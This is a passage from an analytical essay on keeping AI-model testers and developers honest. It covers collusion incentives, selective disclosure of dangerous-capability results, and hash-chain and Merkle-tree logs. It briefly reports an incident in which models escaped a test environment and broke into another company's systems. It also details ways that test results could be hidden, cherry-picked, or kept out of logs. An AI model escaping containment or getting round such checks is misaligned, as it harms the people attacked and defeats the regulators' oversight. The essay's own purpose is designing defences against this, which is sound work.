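| 90 percent | 59% | 2% |
| 80 percent | 63% | 0% |

The inputs are invented, but the sudden drop in the last column comes from the model. One honest mistake in a hundred is enough to make the mistaken report believable, and the pair can then produce it whenever it benefits them. Baliga's result, that soft information is as good as hard information, therefore depends heavily on the supervisor never making a mistake.

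AI testers make mistakes, such as failing to draw out an ability that a model has, and working conditions can make mistakes more likely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

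### A supervisor who knows only part of the truth

Soft information usually has some value in the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, even though they assume that recipients get the full value of bribes. In Cont's model, that assumption would make soft information worthless. The difference arises because Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' supervisor gets only a clue about the agent's cost and has to propose a side deal before he knows the agent's type.

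Suppose the clue makes the supervisor 80 percent sure that the agent is efficient, and an efficient agent would gain 10 if the supervisor reported the opposite clue. If the supervisor reports the clue truthfully, the principal pays him 10 if the agent turns out to be efficient and charges him 40 if not, which averages to zero. The payment of 10 matches the bribe that an efficient agent would offer.

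The charge of 40 gives the supervisor a new reason to lie. Hiding the clue whenever the agent is inefficient would save him 40 in a fifth of cases, or 8 on average. But if he offers inefficient agents a softer report, efficient agents will pretend to be inefficient unless he pays them 10 more. Efficient agents make up four fifths of cases, so the extra payments also cost him 8 on average, and he gains nothing from the deal.

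A supervisor who cares only about his average payoff will accept these terms, and the principal does as well as if he had seen the clue himself. A cautious supervisor wants compensation for the risk of losing 40. The principal's gain from the clue shrinks toward zero as the supervisor becomes more cautious.

The clue's value also depends on its accuracy. The principal does best with a supervisor whose information is good but incomplete. A clue no better than chance is useless, and so is a perfect one. A supervisor who knows the agent's cost exactly can pay him just that much, so the principal in effect faces a merger of the two.

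This seems to contradict Baliga, whose supervisor is never wrong and is still useful, but the models differ in what limits collusion. Baliga assumes that bribes lose value when they are transferred, however much the supervisor knows. In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, only the supervisor's ignorance limits collusion, so soft information is useless when the two colluders know the same things. If that model is right about what limits collusion, giving testers deeper access to a company would make their opinions better informed but would also make it easier for them to collude with the company.

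### Deals made before the work

The soft reports so far have been about the agent's cost or productivity, but Angelucci and Russo study soft reports about his effort. The supervisor sometimes sees how hard the agent worked but can't prove it, and the principal sees only whether the project succeeded, which depends on luck as well as effort.

They find that the supervisor's usefulness depends on when she and the agent can make side deals. If they can do so only after the work is done, she can't affect his effort, so she arranges whichever pair of reports pays best and the principal learns nothing. If they can also make a deal beforehand, the principal can reward both of them when the project succeeds. The supervisor then wants the agent to work hard, and to motivate him she has to promise not to extort money from him later. If the evidence is soft, the principal should therefore appoint her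 as a monitor at the start rather than as an auditor at the end. The timing of her appointment doesn't matter if the evidence is verifiable.

This is an argument for putting testers inside AI companies while the work is going on, at least for judging how carefully a company behaves. Charnock and colleagues recommend such a continuous presence for other reasons, mainly that companies' systems change quickly. But the regulator would also have to reward the tester and the developer for some success it can observe, such as a long period without serious incidents. Such success would depend largely on luck.

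### Asking the tester and the developer

To apply Baliga's method to AI, a regulator would ask the tester and the developer separately whether the tests had revealed a dangerous ability. If both said no, the developer could release the model. If both said yes, the regulator would restrict the release and pay the tester a reward. If they disagreed, the developer couldn't release the model and the tester would get nothing.

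The developer would have to know what the tester found. It often will, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators working inside a company show the company their report before publication. Baliga's payments can still work despite some contact of this kind, because he assumes that the tester and developer can coordinate their answers. But contact also makes it easier for them to agree to stay silent.

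A developer can see every transcript and still not know what the tester concluded from them. This may make bribery harder, but it also means the developer can't serve as a second witness to the tester's conclusions. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the agent doesn't know the supervisor's signal.

It is easy to make the developer's reward depend on the report, because permission to release a model is worth far more than any fee. Making the tester's pay depend on the report would go against current advice. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid payments from developers that depend on the outcome. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. Any such rules would have to allow a reward from the regulator.

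The developer must also prefer confirming a danger to disputing it. In the supplier model, the agent is indifferent between the two because he earns no profit either way. But an AI company that confirms a danger may face lawsuits and bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues mention both kinds of worry, and add that courts may force disclosure of documents a company has shared. Disagreement would have to be worse for the developer than all this, so the regulator would need to be willing to block a model, possibly a safe one, because two reports differ.

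That power would also let the tester extort developers. In Baliga's table, a supervisor who has seen nothing earns nothing by saying so, so he can threaten to say "low" without losing anything. A low-cost agent would then lose a profit of 40. In AI testing, the developer of a harmless model could lose an entire release. Angelucci and Russo, whose model includes such threats, note that Baliga leaves out opportunism by one party alone.

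Honest disagreement may be an even bigger problem. In the supplier example, the principal's average gain with Baliga's method is 200 − 97.6, or 102.4, and he loses all of it whenever the answers differ. If the supervisor and agent are always honest but read the evidence differently 10 percent of the time, his average gain falls to about 92. He would get 100 with no supervisor, so the method is worthwhile only if they disagree less than about 2.3 percent of the time.

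AI testers and developers probably disagree about matters of judgment more often than that. Charnock and colleagues expect that the two sides may not even agree on when a tester has enough evidence to stop. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on how bias, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect evaluators' judgments, and warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones.

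The same paper recommends that testers be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. This third answer would also spare people who are honestly unsure from guessing what the other side will say. But if the regulator allows a release after two reports of "insufficient evidence", the answer becomes another form of joint silence. Much depends on what the regulator does by default, and *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* finds that Baliga's result also depends on this.

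A gentler approach is to treat disagreement as a reason for a second test. If honest disagreements occur 10 percent of the time in the supplier example, the principal can spend up to 24 settling each one before he would be better off without a supervisor. This works for findings that someone else can check. For a truly soft finding, a second test only adds a third opinion, though that opinion may come from someone with no ties to the developer.

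Regulators could also ask more people. Baliga speculates that collusion becomes more expensive as more people share the information, which makes it more useful to have them report on each other. Many employees at an AI company know what its tests showed. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview staff and compare their answers with the official account, but warn that employees may censor themselves. Asking more people helps less if employees stay silent without being paid to, because they expect everyone else to stay silent and, under Baliga's payments, a person who speaks up alone earns nothing.

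## What should a regulator conclude when a result is missing?

A test report may list no dangers because the tester looked and found none, found some and hid them, or never looked. The report reads the same in each case, so the regulator has to judge how likely each explanation is.

An empty report is only mildly reassuring, even from an honest tester. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test reveals it in 60 percent of the models that have it. Honest testers report 12 dangers and send in 88 empty reports. Eight of those 88 reports are for dangerous models, so an empty report lowers the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 9 percent. If testers hide everything they find, or never look, all 100 reports are empty and the probability stays at 20 percent.

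In this example, testers can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The regulator can conclude much more from a missing result if developers of safe models have evidence of safety to present.

### Apples in a box

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer will count them later. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to state the true number.

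In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of his data but cannot falsify any of it. A buyer who considers the salesman's motives treats withheld data as unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as another example. If the argument applied fully to AI, regulators could rely on a ban on lying without forcing anyone to publish results.

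But Milgrom points out that the model assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman's buyers likewise know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One of his answers is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for a manager with no news.

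Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, but that a test now always shows whether a model is dangerous and developers show only good results. If every model was tested and the regulator knows this, it sees 80 good results and can conclude that the other 20 models are dangerous. If developers tested only half of the models, chosen without regard to danger, the regulator sees 40 good results and 60 models without one. Of those 60, 10 have bad results that their developers are hiding. The other 50 were never tested, and 10 of them are also dangerous. So 20 of the 60 models without a result are dangerous, or one in three.

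| Share of models tested | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 50 percent | 33% |
| 75 percent | 50% |
| 90 percent | 71% |
| 99 percent | 96% |
| All | 100% |

If a regulator blocks only models that are at least as likely to be dangerous as safe, it would let through models with no reported result until three quarters of all models had been tested. Until then, a developer could avoid a block by hiding a bad result.

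### What a register adds

If testers must register each test before they run it, the regulator can divide the 60 models with no reported result into two groups. Ten have a registered test, and all ten are dangerous. The other 50 were never tested, and 20 percent of them are dangerous, the same rate as among all models. The register doesn't show which of those 50 are dangerous.

The best evidence on registers comes from medicine. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application, and state in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. They later submit the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants,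 involving 12,564 patients, with what appeared in medical journals.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) apparently successful, whereas the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials positive. The average benefit of the drugs over a placebo looked about a third larger in the journals (0.41 instead of 0.31 on a standard scale). Eleven unsuccessful trials were published as positive, although the main result that the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two played it down in favour of a more flattering one.

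Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies hadn't submitted the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA saw the disappointing trials, but doctors, like Dye's investors, couldn't draw conclusions from the absence of studies they had never heard of.

Publication has improved since. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47 percent), compared with 11 percent for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the average benefit by half as much. Public registration of trials became a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. These rules may well explain the improvement, but 15 trials is a small sample, and the newer trials were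 also about three times as large.

Public registers have also had many gaps. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined eight studies of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005 and found that researchers had registered only 622 of the 938 trials. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, about 36 percent of the completed trials that began in 2007 and were listed in the main American register had posted results, a higher share than for any earlier year. Because so many honest researchers leave gaps, a regulator can't infer much from a missing result.

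AI tests are easier to keep off a register than drug trials, which need patients, doctors and hospitals. A developer can run a test on its own computers in an afternoon and register it only if the model passes. In the example, the ten developers with bad results would not register, and a missing result would again mean danger one time in three. A register works better for outside testers, because the regulator can require an entry when the developer signs the contract or gives the tester access, before either knows the result.

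### When the evidence has gone

Courts have long dealt with people who lose or destroy evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't give them back. The goldsmith didn't produce them in court, so the chief justice told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality when it set the damages. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. Grossman's apple buyers reason the same way, and the inference was sound in both cases because everyone knew that the evidence existed and who had it.

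American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that such records were unfavourable only if the party who lost them meant to keep them from the other side. The rule doesn't apply if the party can restore or replace the records. Someone who loses files through carelessness may have lost files that would have helped them, so the loss is weak evidence of what the files contained.

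A regulator could treat a registered test with no result in the same way, which would make hiding results less valuable. In the earlier supplier example, the agent loses a profit of 40 if its low cost is proven, and the principal has to offer the supervisor 32 to show the proof. Suppose the principal notices missing proof half the time and then pays the low price anyway. Hiding the proof then saves the agent only 20 on average, so a reward of 16 is enough, and the expected cost falls from 97.6 to 92.8. The principal doesn't have to fine anyone, so it doesn't matter how much money the supervisor has to lose.

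Accidental losses complicate this policy. If testers hide nothing but lose 5 percent of their records by mistake, 100 registered tests leave five missing results, and on average one of those five models is dangerous, the same 20 percent as among all models. The better the policy deters concealment, the larger the share of missing results that are accidental. But if the regulator starts to excuse them, testers again have a reason to hide bad results. It is usually sensible to repeat the test at the developer's expense, much as courts applying Rule 37(e) first look for a replacement for lost evidence. A safe model will probably pass again, and the developer of a dangerous one will have gained only some time.

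The regulator also has to ask who lost the record. If a missing result counts against the developer, a tester can threaten to conceal a good one, and a regulator that wants to block a model for other reasons may want that result to disappear. Vafaï (2012), in *Information in Hierarchies*, studies a supervisor who may conceal evidence for the agent's benefit or for the principal's, depending on what he has found, and finds that the principal does best to prevent both kinds of concealment. This is a reason to let the developer keep a copy of the test results as well.

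### No approval without proof

The strictest policy is to refuse approval to every model until someone proves it safe. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* finds that honest reports require no payment under such a default, because the agent wants the proof disclosed.

Suppose the agent's cost in the supplier example is high only 20 percent of the time. The principal offers 60 by default and pays 100 only if the supervisor proves that the cost is high, which the supervisor can do in 60 percent of high-cost cases. The principal gains 124 on average, compared with 112 without a supervisor, and pays the supervisor no reward.

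The result depends on hard evidence. If the supervisor can simply declare that the cost is high, every low-cost agent will want to pay him to do so. The principal would have to pay the supervisor 32 each time he resisted, which would reduce the average gain to 98.4, so the principal does better without a supervisor. The paper also finds that a supervisor's career can make matters worse when evidence is soft. He wants to look like someone who finds proof, and he can do that by reporting what the agent wants. A tester with a reputation for clearing models would have the same temptation. The paper's remedy is for the principal to tell the supervisor's next employer less about his record.

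Developers can rarely offer hard proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so they will instead offer a set of failed attempts to elicit the ability, and they can choose which attempts to include.

The model from the first section breaks into a copy of a hospital's network in 14 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 22 percent chance of failing every attempt in a batch of ten. A developer who runs ten batches has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one with no successes. The developer can file only that batch, with complete logs, and a regulator who checks every line will find nothing wrong.

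In one version of Milgrom's sales model, the salesman has many observations but the buyer can take in only a few, so the salesman shows the best ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many observations there are and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. A regulator who sees one clean batch of tests is in a similar position, but can't make the same correction without knowing whether the developer ran one batch or fifty.

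### Twenty-seven variants

A public dispute about AI rankings shows how much selection of this kind might matter. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to score each model and rank the models on a closely watched leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard and made only the best one public. Leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on that leaderboard and another 16 on a separate one for vision. A later version of the paper adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

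Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. They want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

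Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit several variants. It estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It added that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Arena also argued that if one variant really is better, helping a company find it is part of what a benchmark is for.

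Arena is right to separate real differences from luck. A company that releases the best of 27 variants hasn't misled anyone about that variant, except to the extent that luck raised its score. But the overlapping margins of error don't refute the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 is a better remedy. It keeps a score from private testing preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The earlier selection doesn't affect these new votes, so the effect of luck on the score should fade.

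Arena's policy still allows companies to test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. This may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but a safety regulator should care about the discarded variants too. If 26 close variants of a model can break into a hospital's network and the released one apparently can't, the released model is probably close to being able to. By contrast, Arena says it can't pause or end the test of a public model once the test has begun, which is closer to what a regulator would want.

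A regulator that doesn't know how many tests a developer ran can still ask how many hidden tests it would take to undermine a result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate this for a model's lead over a competitor. The answer depends on how similar the hidden variants are, because near-identical models offer fewer chances of a lucky score. In one set of scenarios, testing 27 related variants raised the lead needed for statistical support by the same amount as testing 5 to 19 fully independent ones. Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 lacked statistical support even if the companies had hidden nothing. Hidden selection therefore mattered only for the other three, one of which would lose its support if the company had tested as few as three variants.

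The same question is useful for safety tests. Suppose the regulator wants to rule out a success rate of 14 percent or more, and accepts a 5 percent risk of being fooled. A batch of ten attempts with no successes fails this standard even if the developer ran no others, while a batch of 50 with no successes would meet it even if the developer had discarded 95 other batches of that size. To beat the standard by reporting only a batch with no successes, the developer would need to run about 4,800 attempts, which would be expensive and hard to keep from the staff.

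### Paying the tester not to look

A developer who never runs a test has no results to hide or select. If the regulator approves untested models and blocks those with bad results, testing can only hurt the developer. Of the 100 developers in the earlier example, 20 would lose their approval by testing and none would gain anything. A duty to report every result discourages testing further, because developers can no longer test privately and show only the good results. The regulator therefore has to decide how to treat untested models before it tightens the reporting rules.

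Testers too may prefer not to know about problems. Dalton's factory inspectors, for example, telephoned before their visits without needing a bribe. An AI tester who wants another contract can avoid bad news by choosing tests that the model is likely to pass or by giving the developer time to prepare.

The developer can also pay the tester not to look. In the supplier example, a supervisor who looks has a 60 percent chance of finding proof that the agent's cost is low, which would take away the agent's profit of 40. A low-cost agent will therefore pay up to 24 to stop the supervisor from looking, of which 19.2 reaches the supervisor. The supervisor can infer from the offer that the cost is low, because a high-cost agent has no reason to make one. If he refuses and looks, he spends 3 on the work and has a 60 percent chance of earning the reward, so the reward must be 37 to make looking worthwhile.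 That is 5 more than is needed to stop him from hiding proof. The expected cost is then 99.1, so the supervisor is barely worth hiring. The higher reward is an example of the wider pay gap that Bac and Kucuksenel recommend.

Making evidence harder to destroy doesn't help with this kind of collusion, because the supervisor agrees not to look and there is no evidence to destroy. A destruction cost of 20 would let the principal cut the reward from 37 to 12, but the supervisor would then make only 4.2 by looking and could make 19.2 by agreeing not to. Cutting the reward would therefore move the bribe to an earlier stage, where it pays for not looking instead of for destroying evidence. If the principal keeps the reward at 37 to prevent this, the secure records save him nothing.

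A penalty for not inspecting would help. If the supervisor expects to lose 15 by skipping the inspection, the bribe is worth 4.2 to him, no more than he makes by inspecting. A reward of 12 is then enough again, and the expected cost returns to 91.6. Both the secure records and the duty to inspect are necessary, because either one alone leaves the supervisor a cheap way to avoid reporting.

A regulator can penalize a tester for skipping a test only if it required that test. A list of required tests also makes a missing result easier to interpret. In the example with 100 models, a missing result for a required test means the developer either broke the rule by skipping the test or is hiding the result. The regulator can withhold approval without working out which.

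The pair could still run every test on the list badly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of a hundred. Fifty attempts will miss the ability about 60 percent of the time, while 500 will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. The regulator can therefore require a minimum number of attempts, each with a minimum token budget and a standard set of tools. Testers should also have to state the number in advance, so they can't stop early when the results look bad or continue until they look good. How well a tester prompts the model is harder to regulate, since it depends largely on skill and judgment.

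A fixed list of required tests has its own drawbacks. Developers can train a model to do well on tests they know are coming, and the list won't cover new dangers. The regulator could keep some tests secret, or draw them at random from a larger pool shortly before testing begins. This would also make it harder for a developer to bribe a tester to neglect the tests that matter, because neither would know in advance which tests those were. For dangers that nobody has thought to list, the regulator still needs testers who want to find something, and a penalty for skipping required tests gives them no reason to look beyond those tests.

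## How can a log show that a test record was altered or deleted?

A tester who has run all 500 required attempts can still delete the 60 transcripts that would most embarrass the developer. Long before computers, scientists guarded against such deletions with the laboratory notebook, which Haber and Stornetta (1991) describe in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Its numbered pages are sewn in, and the researcher fills them in order and leaves none blank, so removing a page leaves a gap. A notary stamps the notebook regularly, which makes it hard to substitute a whole new one. But a tester can change or delete a computer file without leaving any trace on the disk. Haber and Stornetta set out to give digital records the notebook's properties without relying on anyone's honesty.

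### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

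Haber and Stornetta require a hash function to be easy to compute, and require that nobody can find two different inputs with the same output in any realistic amount of time. A regulator who holds a transcript's fingerprint can then ask for the transcript months later, hash it and compare the two fingerprints. If they match, the tester hasn't changed the transcript. The regulator doesn't have to store or read the transcript in the meantime, which is useful if it contains instructions for a nerve agent or a developer's trade secrets.

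Someone can guess a short, predictable record from its fingerprint. A verdict is either "pass" or "fail", so anyone who sees its fingerprint can hash both words and see which one matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random number to each verdict before hashing it.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. MD4, which Haber and Stornetta gave as an example of a practical hash function, seemed reasonably secure in 1991, but cryptographers broke it within a few years. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old records and their certificates again with a newer function before the old one is broken.

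### Chains

The tester could send the regulator 500 separate fingerprints, but a chain makes the last one stand for all of them. The tester computes each fingerprint from the new record joined to the previous fingerprint:

f₁ = H(r₁), f₂ = H(f₁ ‖ r₂), and so on up to f₅₀₀ = H(f₄₉₉ ‖ r₅₀₀)

Here H is the hash function, r₁ is the first record and ‖ means "joined to". Changing record 17 changes f₁₇, which changes f₁₈, and so on. If the regulator holds f₅₀₀, the tester can't change, remove, insert or reorder any record without producing a mismatch.

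A chain that only the tester holds can't show that a record was altered or deleted, because the tester can change record 17 and recompute every later fingerprint in seconds. Until somebody else has a fingerprint from the chain, the tester can destroy a finding with almost no effort.

In Haber and Stornetta's version, a company timestamps documents for many customers. Each customer's certificate contains a serial number, the time, the document's fingerprint and a link to the previous certificate, and the company tells each customer who came next. A sceptic can call the next customer, check that her certificate refers to the earlier one, and continue along the chain. The only remaining way to cheat is to prepare a false chain longer than any sceptic would follow.

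Publishing a chain's current fingerprint makes the chain's history much harder to rewrite. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has run such a chain since 1995, and the chain's current fingerprint has appeared in the *New York Times*. To rewrite the chain's history, Surety would have to replace the newspapers that readers and libraries have kept.

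### Trees

Checking one record against the end of a chain requires working through every later link. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen record belongs to a log of 80 million records. Their system, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needs only 3 kilobytes.

Suppose a log contains eight test transcripts. The tester hashes each one to get a, b, c and so on up to h, then hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains:

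```
                  root
              /          \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

The root is the fingerprint of the whole log. To prove that the third transcript is in the log, the tester gives the regulator the transcript and the hashes d, ab and efgh. The regulator hashes the transcript to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result equals the root the regulator already holds, the transcript was in the log when the tester computed that root. The regulator learns nothing about the contents of the other seven transcripts.

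Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 500 transcripts contains at most nine hashes, and one for a log of a million contains at most 20, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A second kind of proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the regulator received the root abcd when the log had four transcripts, and now receives the root for eight. The tester supplies efgh, and the regulator checks that combining it with its own copy of abcd gives the new root. If the tester had altered the third transcript in between, the new tree would contain a different value in place of abcd, and no value of efgh would make the regulator's result match the new root.

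The method also works when the earlier log doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree. Suppose a log grows from six transcripts to eight. The old root combines abcd with ef, so the tester supplies abcd, ef and gh. The first two reproduce the old root, and all three produce the new one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, shows that such a proof needs at most one more hash than the number of levels in the tree, or ten hashes for 500 transcripts. The specification also puts one marker in front of records and another in front of internal hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

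### A log for 500 attempts

Certificate Transparency uses these trees to keep public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. A company that issues certificates may give one to an impostor, so issuers submit their certificates to the logs, and website owners check the logs for certificates they didn't request. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to submit them.

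A regulator could likewise reject any test result that isn't in a log, but this would be less effective. An issuer has to log its certificates because it wants browsers to accept them, but a tester protecting a developer would log only the good results. The tester therefore has to log each attempt before anyone knows how it will turn out. Haber and Stornetta make a similar point about company files. If a company stamps every document on the day it is written, it is too late to change one by the time anyone realises it is incriminating.

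For the test on the copy of a hospital's network, the log could work like this:

| When | What the tester logs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Task, number of attempts, model version, tools, token budget and grader | Choosing the test to suit the results |
| Start of each attempt | The attempt's number | Dropping an attempt that goes badly |
| End of each attempt | Fingerprints of the transcript and the verdict | Changing either one later |
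| End of the run | Total attempts, including crashes | Cutting off the last part of the log |

The tester should send the latest root to the regulator after every entry. The tester can still rewrite any entry made since the last root was sent, so hourly reports would leave up to an hour of attempts unprotected. Roots are small enough to send this often, as more than a thousand take up only about 32 kilobytes.

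A tester who reaches the model over the internet can't hash its files, so the developer has to supply that hash for the log. The tester can hash a grading program, which lets the regulator run the same program on the transcripts later. If a person grades the attempts, the tester can log only the grader's written instructions.

The regulator needs to know the planned number of attempts to detect deletions from the end of the log. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, points out that a chain with its end cut off is itself a valid chain. If the tester deleted the last 100 attempts before sending their fingerprints, the remaining 400 would pass every mathematical check, and the regulator would notice only because the plan called for 500.

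These features discourage testers from destroying findings mainly by making it more likely that the regulator will notice. In the supplier example, a supervisor with 50 to lose would report honestly without a reward only if the chance of detection was at least 64 percent. A tester who destroys 60 of 500 logged transcripts has a 64 percent chance of being caught if the regulator asks for just eight, chosen at random. If the regulator asks for 20, the chance rises to 93 percent. But a tester who destroys only ten transcripts has an 85 percent chance of going undetected if the regulator asks for eight. The regulator should therefore ask for all the transcripts unless there is a good reason to keep some confidential.

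Detection deters a tester only if the regulator doesn't accept excuses too readily. Suppose the regulator treats losses of up to 5 percent of transcripts as accidents. The tester can then delete 25 of the 70 successful transcripts and report 45 successes in 475 attempts, or 9.5 percent instead of 14. Repeating only the 25 missing attempts hardly corrects the rate, because all 25 were successes and the model will succeed in only three or four of the replacements. The regulator should either repeat the whole test or count every missing attempt as a success, which brings the rate back to 14 percent.

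The log doesn't restore records that the tester has destroyed. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records in its own custody, and aim only to detect the destruction. If the transcript of attempt 217 is missing, the regulator can prove that it existed and that the tester can no longer produce it, but has to infer what the transcript contained.

### Two logs for two readers

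A tester could keep two versions of the log, showing a British regulator one with 70 successes and a European regulator another with 10. Each version would pass every check if examined alone. Computer scientists call this equivocation, and Laurie and colleagues admit that their design doesn't prevent it. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone adds a further safeguard.

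Crosby and Wallach propose that the recipients compare fingerprints, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Two different fingerprints for the same log at the same length prove that the operator has cheated, without anyone having to read a transcript. The scheme assumes that at least one of the people checking is incorruptible.

Anyone willing to store a few kilobytes can serve as a witness, including a university, a newspaper or a rival developer. The fingerprints they store reveal almost nothing about the model. Witnesses also protect the tester and developer from a regulator that wants to erase a good result, because the regulator can't change the witnesses' copies either.

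Witnesses make concealment harder, since a tester who wants to replace the log has to bribe all of them. To make it harder still, Haber and Stornetta propose using the document's fingerprint to select the witnesses from a public list. A cheat then has to keep changing the document until every witness selected is corrupt. If half the people on the list are corrupt and a document needs 10 signatures, this takes about 1,000 tries, which a computer can do almost instantly by adding spaces to the end of the file. With 60 signatures, it takes about a billion billion. AI testing probably doesn't have enough independent bodies for such a list, so a regulator would do better to choose a few witnesses whose interests conflict.

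### Runs that never reach the log

All these checks concern what happens to a record after the tester logs it. Crosby and Wallach note that a dishonest user can put garbage into a log, which will then preserve it perfectly. A tester who invents a transcript and logs it on time therefore passes every check described so far.

A tester can also run the tests before logging a plan. Like the developer who filed only a clean batch, the tester runs ten batches of ten in private and picks one with no successes. The tester then logs a plan for a single batch of ten, records a start time and enters the clean batch as if it were new. The log makes it no harder to conceal the other nine batches.

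Haber and Stornetta explain that a timestamp proves a document existed by a certain time, but the document may be much older. A tester could therefore timestamp old transcripts and present them as new. The regulator could issue a random number on the day of the test and require it in every prompt, but the tester could type the number into the old transcripts.

Their solution is to make the stamp part of the event itself. A telephone exchange, for example, could refuse to connect a call unless it carries a link to the previous one. In AI testing, the computer that runs the model could refuse any prompt that doesn't carry the log's latest fingerprint. Every attempt would then have an entry in the log, provided the tester has no other way to reach the model.

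A log can reveal only changes made after a record enters it, so its value as evidence depends on who controls the point where the record is made. If the tester's own software makes the record, the tester can change a transcript before hashing it. If the tester might cheat alone, it is better to make the record on the developer's servers, because they receive every prompt and produce every answer. This doesn't help if the two collude, because they can falsify the record before logging it, however good the log's mathematics.

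Gomes Marques applies a similar distinction to records of what AI agents do. His draft treats a record made inside the agent's own program as only an observation, because the program is recording its own activity. A record made by a separate relay on the network ranks higher, but only for traffic that passes through the relay. The network also has to block every other route and refuse any request that the relay can't record. A regulator could run such a relay between the tester and the model. The tester could still delete its own copies, but the regulator would have fingerprints of the originals. A developer who wanted to help the tester would have to provide a second, secret route to the model.

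### Capture now, judge later

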